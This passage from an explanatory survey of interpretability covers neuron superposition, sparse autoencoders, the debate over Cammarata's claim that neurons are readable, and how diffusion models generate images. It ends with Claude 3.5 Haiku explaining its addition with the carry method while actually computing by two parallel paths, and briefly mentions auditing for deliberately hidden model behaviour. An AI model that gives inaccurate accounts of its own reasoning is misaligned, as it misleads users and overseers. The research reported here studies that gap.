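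Two directions picked at random in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016, so a large network could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between each pair.

The toy model shows that a network can do this, but not that any particular polysemantic neuron came about this way. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic, the simplest being a rotation. Suppose one neuron computes the sum of two features and another computes their difference. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though the features' directions are at right angles and don't overlap.

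### Sparse autoencoders and their losses

If features do overlap, a person has to separate them before reading anything. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It works in two steps:

features = ReLU(encoder weights × activations + bias)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × features + bias

The list of features is often many times longer than the list of activations. Training penalises the SAE for the difference between the rebuilt and real activations. It also penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. On the toy network's two middle numbers, a perfect SAE would find the five arrows and switch on the right one or two each time. On a language model, researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that switch it on, as they had once tried to do with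 neurons.

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, and the errors do more damage than they seem to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which can do further damage. Papers tended to understate the damage by reporting the loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because lowering the loss takes more computing power when it is already low. Bushnaq added that an SAE could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

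SAEs also draw practical complaints. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on disputes in the field, mentions that training them relies more on judgment than on established method, and that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect concepts in language models and use them to steer the models.

SAEs rest on the assumption that a direction in the activations stands for a concept and that its length stands for the concept's strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a direction that violates this assumption. Adding it to a language model's activations steered the model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated one. Because these directions were trained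 to behave this way, they are not evidence that models use such directions on their own. But they do show that later layers don't have to process more of the same direction as more of the same concept.

Meanwhile, the case for replacing neurons with SAE features had weakened. An SAE is supposed to describe each computation with only a few active features, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons were just as sparse. They then traced circuits directly through the neurons, without training a second network.

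### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, who helped produce the original interpretation of InceptionV1, re-examined the network and changed his mind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the famous examples of superposition were mistakes and that most neurons in both image and language models have a readable meaning.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is detecting a V shape common to both. The connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons, which the team had taken for a way of storing "car", were ordinary generalisation. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it, and Cammarata now says that none does: "nothing reads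 that combination." He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second one.

Olah and Cammarata had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools. Designers have since changed how deep networks are built so that the later layers learn better. When he retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Unlike the sparse training that Gao and colleagues used, these changes need little extra computing power, and engineers had already adopted them for other reasons.

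Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests the two explanations better than any single neuron can. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, not the mixtures of unrelated things we would expect if networks combined such things when they ran short of neurons. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for many particular cars.

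Many neurons still respond to more than one thing. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron builds on what it already detects to detect related things as training goes on. One neuron in a language model started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who hadn't seen how the neuron developed during training might think it detected two unrelated things.

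Not every study of image classifiers agrees with him. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examines AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and finds that its neurons explain its behaviour less completely than principal components do and are harder to understand. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and each one usually combines many neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the later improvements, so both findings could be true, but then "already clean" would describe only networks with a modern design.

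### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In such models, a neuron multiplies two totals, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a "pole" of the neuron and can have its own meaning. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. Roughly 7% do two related things, and the remaining 2–4% are unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

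In 2023, attempts to interpret individual neurons had discouraging results. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it represented.

Only part of the rise from 1.7% to 90% is progress in understanding, because the two projects studied different models and measured different things. The 2023 project produced a description of each neuron and tested how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The 2026 audit counted each neuron's jobs, and the count depends heavily on how many of the neuron's weaker activations are included. One neuron in the audit responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three.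 An automated tool had also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, but when the researchers looked more closely, they found that the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata describes the number as a rough guide, which he included because early readers of the essay felt lost without one. In the sets of neurons he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

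Cammarata now works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools for language models and the life sciences. Goodfire has a large commercial interest in the idea that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is also retracting a result that helped make his name, and other people can repeat his measurements on open models, as some already have.

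### How many neurons a model needs

Leaving weak activations out of the count is fair if they do not matter much. Goodfire tested this in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

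Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The neurons influenced the rest of the model mostly through their extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The team also sorted each neuron's activations into "modes", each with its own function, by tracing what drove the neuron and what used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but the team says some are polysemantic.

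They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because random text is rarely about the neuron's topic and even a vague description could pass.
- The second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the team switched the neuron off and put these predictions in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that any such prediction could have repaired. This is a harder test, but it covered only the range of strong activations.
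- The agents wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that merely summed up the known examples would probably not allow this.

The sparsity result came from one model, and a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried the same kind of test on 23. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. As models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose, as it did in all four families of dense models (models without experts):

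| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8%, or 320 of 4,096 neurons, is favourable because it leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is on for every token and which Goodfire kept whole. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, it needs 12%.

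Neurons inside experts may also be less selective than they appear. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group clustered the same tokens by similarity, using a standard statistical method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these clusters as they did within the experts. So in those models, the apparent selectivity came largely from sorting the tokens first. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

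These counts don't directly test the 90% figure, since a model can need few neurons for each token and still have neurons that are hard to name. The group says it will test that claim in a later study. A falling share is good news about how networks are organised, but a person who wants to know how the largest Gemma 3 model produced one token must consider 286,000 neurons, compared with 14,000 in the smallest.

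### Two Johns and one neuron

Researchers have usually named neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer carries from layer to layer. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap translated these patterns into words with the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers.

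One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, pushes the model toward "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks as odd as the one for cats and cars if you judge it only by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts are harder to locate, because making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. But most of the neurons involved stood for something related to the fact, so a reader could see what kind of information the model was using. Shone and Dunlap worked in a fellowship programme at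 Anthropic and used a different method from Goodfire's, so their results provide support from outside Goodfire.

Their John neuron also shows that the number of things a neuron responds to depends on how we define the concept. It responds to one thing if the concept is the word "John", and two if the concept is a person or a piece of software. The V shape in InceptionV1 raises the same difficulty. People have words for cats and cars but no everyday word for the shape they share, so a researcher looking for familiar categories will see a muddle. As Hill argued about wet noses, that is no reason to call the network mysterious, but it does mean that some of the 90% depends on the inventiveness of the person or agent choosing the names. Tigges and colleagues guard against this by requiring their descriptions to predict activations, which a clever but empty label would not do.

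### The objections

The essay got an excited reception, with one researcher calling it the most important AI paper of the year. Others were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* relays three objections:

- Christopher Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as hardly more than a hunch, which leaves the hard problems as hard as they were.
- Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. He also objected that the public would get an unrealistic idea of the field from the essay.
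- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had led the work on the network that adds on a clock face, called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Potts is not hostile to the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written a year earlier for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, discusses the scepticism and dismissal that interpretability researchers put up with. His word "hunch" was a fair description of Cammarata's essay in October, and Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. The word is less fair since the November studies, which include measurements that other people can repeat.

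testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a more specific complaint about those measurements, which is that they depend on the texts that the researchers fed to the model. People want to look inside a model mainly because it may do something unexpected in a situation nobody tried. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, or on prompts written to get round its safety training. The post proposes these as tests, along with a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. For ordinary text, Goodfire's results are fairly convincing. For the strange cases, which matter most to people worried about safety, the question is open.

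Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Names for the parts and an account of the whole

Cammarata's 90% is the share of parts that have a recognisable job, while Hilton's 0.01% is a guess at how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. They can both be true, just as a person can name every component on a circuit board without knowing what the board does.

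The network that adds on a clock face is small, and a single frequency describes most of its neurons, which is about as clear as a neuron's meaning gets. Yet the addition seems to work only because the errors of many neurons cancel out, and describing neurons one at a time misses this. In the largest Gemma 3 model, describing each neuron needed for a single token in ten words would take nearly three million words, without covering how the neurons affect one another.

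Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps that helps explain why the connections might be harder to read than the neurons. ("MLP neurons" are the ordinary neurons this section has been discussing, as opposed to attention heads.) She thinks that a well-trained model working near its full capacity packs features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs the compression much more, because the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons that all communicate through one list of a few thousand numbers. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use up more capacity than the packing saved. She also notes that a method for breaking a model's weights into working parts found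 fewer parts than there were neurons, whereas packed neurons should have yielded more.

The 2022 toy model fits this view quite well. Its two middle numbers are plain sums with no ReLU, so they are more like the residual stream than like neurons.

If Linsefors is right, even a reader with a good name for every neuron cannot simply read off how the neurons are connected. The strength of the connection from one neuron to a later one depends on how much the pattern the first adds overlaps with the pattern the second responds to. Patterns that share a small space overlap even when the model has no use for the connection, just as neighbouring arrows in the five-feature example overlap by 0.31. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these unneeded connections interference weights. They can be large, and so look important, even between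 unrelated parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

Even a perfect set of readable parts would leave the connections between them tangled. Turner and colleagues make this point about SAE features, but it applies equally to neurons. So far, they are working on a tiny one-layer transformer, trying to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones by measuring how strongly each affects the output and whether it helps or harms. If this worked at scale, people could delete the accidental connections and read the rest.

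Neuron descriptions alone are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped to show how it was hidden.

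## An image generator: what it learns about shape, light and space

InceptionV1 only has to label photographs, whereas an image generator has to produce pictures in which some objects stand in front of others and the shadows fit the light, although it learned from flat grids of pixels. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. Researchers can explain much of what the simpler diffusion models produce without reading their weights one by one.

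### Making a picture out of noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this method could produce high-quality images. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The software takes a training image x₀, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and picks a random step number t from 1 to 1,000.

2. It mixes the image with noise ε, which is a random number for every pixel value:

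   noisy image = √ᾱ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε

The number ᾱ depends only on t. It is almost 1 at the first step and almost 0 at the last, where about 0.6% of the image's original contrast remains.

3. The network receives the noisy image and t, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference, added up over the whole image:

   loss = ‖ε − predicted ε‖²

To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and the software subtracts a small part of that prediction, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. It does this 1,000 times, but adds no fresh noise the last time. Text-to-image systems also give the network a description of the picture at every step.

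Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since subtracting either one from the noisy image gives the other, so researchers also call the network a denoiser.

### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

When an image is very noisy, many clean images could lie behind it. The squared loss is lowest if the network outputs their average, weighted by how likely each one is. For a finite training set, there is an exact formula for this ideal denoiser, which *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives. It uses a simpler convention, in which noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image without shrinking it first:

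D(x; σ) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the noisy image and the yᵢ are the training images. If each image is a single pixel and the training set contains only −1 and +1, the formula reduces to tanh(x/σ²). At x = 0.5 and σ = 1, +1 gets 73% of the weight and −1 gets 27%, so the estimate is 0.46.

The software moves x towards the estimate as it lowers the noise. In the version without fresh noise, halving σ closes half the gap, and removing the last of the noise closes all of it:

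| Noise σ | Current x | Ideal estimate | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Starting from −0.5 leads to −1 in the same way. If the steps are small enough, every starting point except 0 leads to one of the two training examples.

The same thing happens with full-sized images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes it as a feedback loop. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image receives more weight and pulls the picture more strongly towards it. A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible loss on its training set would therefore only reproduce its training images, and slowly. Anything original that a real model produces comes from its failure to reach that loss.

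### Copying comes late in training

Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when this copying starts in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces, and counted a generated face as a copy if it was more than three times closer to one training photograph than to any other.

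The network produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs it trained on. It started copying photographs later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph in the training set, or about 1.2 million steps for a set of 4,096. Larger sets delayed copying even when every step used the entire set, so seeing the same photograph too often alone doesn't explain the copying. The team's explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first, and the ideal denoiser is a very jagged function when there is little noise.

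Diffusion models learn in the opposite order from the network that adds on a clock face, which memorised its examples first and found the general rule later. Engineers can avoid most copying by using a lot of data and stopping the training in time.

### New pictures as patchworks

Kamb and Ganguli wanted to predict which new pictures diffusion models produce. They studied models built entirely from convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. This design limits the network in two ways. The output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it, a property called locality. The network also has shift symmetry, or translational equivariance, so if the input moves two pixels to the left, the output does too.

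They then worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits. It has the same form as the ideal denoiser but averages over patches instead of whole images. To estimate a pixel, it compares the patch around that pixel with every patch in the training set and averages the centre pixels of those patches, giving the best matches the most weight. With shift symmetry alone, it could produce only shifted copies of training images. If locality were the only limit, it could combine parts of different images, but only in their original positions. With both limits, any patch can appear anywhere, so the number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size.

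Their simplest example has a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two images. If the patches are 3 × 3 pixels, the limited denoiser can also produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition because six of the nine pixels have the centre pixel's colour, but stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three do.

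One setting in the theory, the patch size, comes from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli found it by measuring how far an input pixel could be from an output pixel and still affect it. The patches start large and shrink as the noise falls, to less than about five pixels across near the end.

To test the theory, the researchers gave it and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes. For a training set of clothing pictures, both sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, because the patches used late in the process are too small to show how many legs or sleeves the whole picture has.

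The edges of an image also affect what the network generates. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which gives pixels near the edge some information about their position. When the team replaced the zeros with pixels wrapped around from the opposite side, a network trained on handwritten digits generated images that looked more like texture.

This is a different kind of explanation from the one Nanda and colleagues gave for modular addition. The theory predicts individual outputs with high accuracy, but the network cannot be following its procedure literally. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, the procedure compares each patch with about 51 million others from the photographs, which the trained network can no longer access. Researchers do not yet know how the network's weights produce nearly the same outputs.

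The theory works less well for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect each other directly. Kamb and Ganguli compared its predictions with 100 pictures from an existing network of this kind. The median r² was 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal denoiser that only copies. In the largest group of pictures, the network had turned the predicted patchwork into a recognisable object and smoothed out the background. They leave explaining this step to future work, which is an important gap because many diffusion models use attention.

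### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute the locality to the training images rather than to convolutional layers. They found that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional layers, also relies mainly on nearby pixels. In photographs, nearby pixels tend to have similar values, which makes them the most useful. On specialised sets of images, the pattern of useful pixels was very different.

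Levine and Weiss (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither explanation is enough. They trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 faces, then generated images from each variant starting from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training faces, and one that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Another variant, with fewer channels (the parallel sets of features in each layer), produced blurred faces. Data statistics alone can't account for these differences, because every variant had the same training data. Locality alone can't either, because the standard version and the one with fewer channels used equally large patches.

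On the other hand, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* cites earlier findings that models with different designs tend to produce similar pictures when trained on the same data. The small training set may explain the conflict, since with only 1,000 faces a slightly larger network can start to copy its training images. The paper's own results support the patch account, because combining many local denoisers imitated trained networks more closely than earlier methods had. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) has since extended the account to models that work with discrete symbols, counting mismatches between patches instead of measuring squared distance.

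### Depth inside a generator trained on flat images

A patchwork theory does not account for depth, which depends on the layout of the whole scene. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for a representation of depth in the first version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model with attention layers. The model's training included no information about depth.

The team used probes, which are simple linear formulas that estimate a property from a network's activations. They generated 1,000 pictures and discarded unsuitable ones, such as corrupted images and flat comic art. Other networks labelled the remaining 617, marking the main foreground object and estimating the relative distance of every pixel. The team fitted the probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371. As a control, they fitted the same kind of probes to a copy of the model with random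 weights.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the team also altered the activations during the first few steps until the object, or the whole depth map, had moved by about 100 pixels in the probe's output. The model then finished the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. The baseline is how well the original picture already matched the shifted target.

| Test | Result | Baseline |
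|---|---|---|
| Reading the foreground (overlap, 1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Reading depth (error, 0 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Moving the foreground (overlap) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Moving the depth map (error) | 0.63 | 1.02 |

So the model represents depth and uses it to compose the picture, though the interventions only partly worked. The representation also forms early. By the fifth of 15 steps, a probe could read the layout of a hotel room while the picture still looked mostly like noise to a human viewer. The network that supplied the depth labels could not read the layout from the picture itself until step 11.

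The convolutional layers generally represented depth less well than the attention layers. They improved only where the model had shrunk the image to an 8 × 8 grid, so that a 3 × 3 filter covered much of the scene. This fits well with Kamb and Ganguli's results, because their local theory also starts to fail when a model uses attention.

The depth that Chen and colleagues found is approximate. Their labels were another network's estimates and gave only relative distance. One of the layers with the best depth readings has a 16 × 16 grid, and each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the finished picture. That is enough to put a chair in front of a wall, but perspective requires much more precision.

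### Shadows and lines that do not fit

In a photograph, a point X metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and Z metres away appears at a distance from the centre proportional to X/Z. Two rails that run one metre to either side of that line therefore appear at ±0.5 when they are 2 metres away, ±0.1 at 10 metres and ±0.01 at 100 metres. They converge on a vanishing point, and every edge parallel to them must converge on the same point, even an edge on the far side of the picture.

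In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether generated pictures follow such rules. They captioned real photographs of rooms and streets with the help of other models, then had four open generators make pictures from those captions. To exclude pictures with obvious flaws in colour or texture, they trained an ordinary classifier to tell real from generated images and focused on the images it could not sort or got wrong.

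They then trained three classifiers without using any pixels as input. The first received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second received the straight lines that software had detected in the picture, and the third received an estimate of the direction of perspective at each point. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it rates a random generated picture as more likely to be fake than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5.

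On pictures where the ordinary classifier scored about 0.5, the line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the perspective classifier 0.84 for outdoor ones. Across all the tests, scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The team trained the classifiers on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky, but the classifiers also worked on pictures from four of the five other generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The fifth, DeepFloyd, needed its own classifier.

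A classifier might separate generated pictures from real ones without detecting any mistakes, since generators might simply prefer certain compositions. Sarkar and colleagues address this by mapping the areas that influenced each classifier most. In their examples, these areas contain real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources. This is good evidence that the errors exist, but it doesn't show how much the classifiers' success depends on them.

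The two studies are compatible, because a generator can have a rough map of what is near and far and still fail to make lines on opposite sides of a picture meet at one point. Sarkar and colleagues say that accurate shadows and perspective need details in distant parts of the image to be very tightly coordinated. Although their full title ends with "for now", they suspected that more data would not be enough and that generators would need a new design.

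### Tests of newer generators

Both studies are dated, because they examined generators from 2023 or earlier. Later systems are much better, but geometry is still a weakness. *ControlVP* (2025), a method for repairing inconsistent vanishing points, used pictures of buildings along straight roads from both older generators and a newer one, FLUX.1-dev. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a broad test of image generation and editing, found that models often neglected shadows and reflections when editing pictures. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) calls mirrors a persistent failure, and its remedy is to impose the geometry of reflection on the generator from outside.

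Drawing a known scene from a new position is a more direct test of whether a generator keeps track of space. *MindView* (2026) compared eleven generators on seven tasks involving several views of a scene. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highest on all seven, from 48.2 to 66.8, so even the best generator had plenty of room to improve. In *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (2026), a model answered questions about a scene using a view that a generator had drawn from the relevant position. Views from Google's Nano Banana lowered the model's accuracy by 4.33%, because objects and viewpoints drifted. The stronger Nano Banana Pro helped somewhat but was still unreliable in hard cases. Giving the generator an explicit camera position helped much more.

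Generators do worst when an entire drawing has to satisfy exact constraints. *BabyVision* (2026) tested three generators on visual puzzles that they had to answer by drawing. Nano Banana Pro solved 18.3% and GPT-Image-1.5 solved 9.8%, and none of the three solved a maze. The paper did not test GPT-Image-2.

Video generators can also be tested on physics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced a test called Physics-IQ, in which a model is given the start of a real video and has to continue it. The results suggested that a model may learn some physical principles from video alone, but that significant challenges remained. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) described newer models, such as Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1, as markedly better than those in the original test.

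*VisPhyWorld* (2026) compared video generators with language models that reconstruct a physical event by writing code for it. Human raters scored the results against the real video and put Google's Veo 3.1 in the top group, along with the best code-writing models. They gave low scores to two other generators, SVD and Cosmos. A good generator's video can look about as convincing as one made with explicit code, at least to people watching short clips.

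### A statistical sense of a scene

The main difference between a program with explicit geometry and a diffusion model is that people can inspect the program's code. *BlenderWorld* (2026) tested AI agents that build scenes in 3D software. One task was a trick photograph in which the shoes of a person lying on the grass line up with a distant tower. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that placed markers on both, calculated where they would appear in the picture, and rejected any misalignment above one millionth. The person still did not properly touch the ground. In another task, GPT-6 Astra represented two people as flat photographs facing the camera. Explicit geometry can be wrong too, but a person can open the file and find the wrong coordinates.

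A diffusion model has no such file. It has something more like a statistical sense of a scene. It has learned how scenes usually look, including which things tend to be near or far, and it uses this to lay out a picture before the details appear. This includes more than surface texture, because changing the depth inside the model moves objects in the picture. But nobody has found a camera position or a lamp with coordinates in these models, and generation includes no step that checks the finished shadows against the light. Chen and colleagues showed that depth affects the picture, but their experiments didn't show whether the model is causal, in the sense of using what would change if someone altered the scene, such as what would happen to every shadow if someone moved a lamp.

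Researchers can train an image generator to output its estimates of depth. *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can produce a depth map in real units of distance. The model drafts an answer to a question about a scene, then decides whether to generate a depth map to confirm or revise it. It scored between 90.8% and 97.9% on three tests of spatial understanding, and the maps helped most with questions that required fine distinctions. A person can check such a map against measurements of the real scene. But the map is also the output of a trained network, so its errors can be as hard to trace as a misplaced shadow in a generated image.

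## A language model adding 36 and 59: what it does and what it says it does

A chatbot, unlike an image generator, can be asked to explain its output, and it will readily answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared one such explanation with the computation inside the model. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But they found that the model had actually combined the results of two paths, one that estimated roughly how big the sum was and another that worked out its last digit.

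### Building a graph of one answer

Lindsey and colleagues took the usual view, which Cammarata now disputes, that a language model's neurons are polysemantic. So they built a replacement model that replaces the neurons with more readable features. Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the inputs to a layer's neurons and predicts their outputs, so it can replace them while the model runs. "Cross-layer" means that each feature can write to later layers as well as its own. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with only a few active at a time.

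The team analyses one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

2. They run the replacement model with the same attention patterns. Wherever its activations differ from the original's, they add an error node that contains the difference.

3. They draw an attribution graph. With the attention patterns and errors fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Every feature becomes a node in the graph, and every contribution becomes an edge.

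4. They prune the graph by deleting nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. Then they sort the remaining features into groups by hand and name the groups.

5. They test the graph on the original model by suppressing or activating a group of features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the names and groups before they see these results.

One of their simplest examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both a two-step path and a shortcut. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model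 completed the original prompt with "Sacramento".

### 36 + 59 by two paths

To find out what the features in the addition graph respond to, the team ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal stripe. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 appears as 200 evenly spaced dots.

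The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | Near 36 and near 60 | End in 6 and 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

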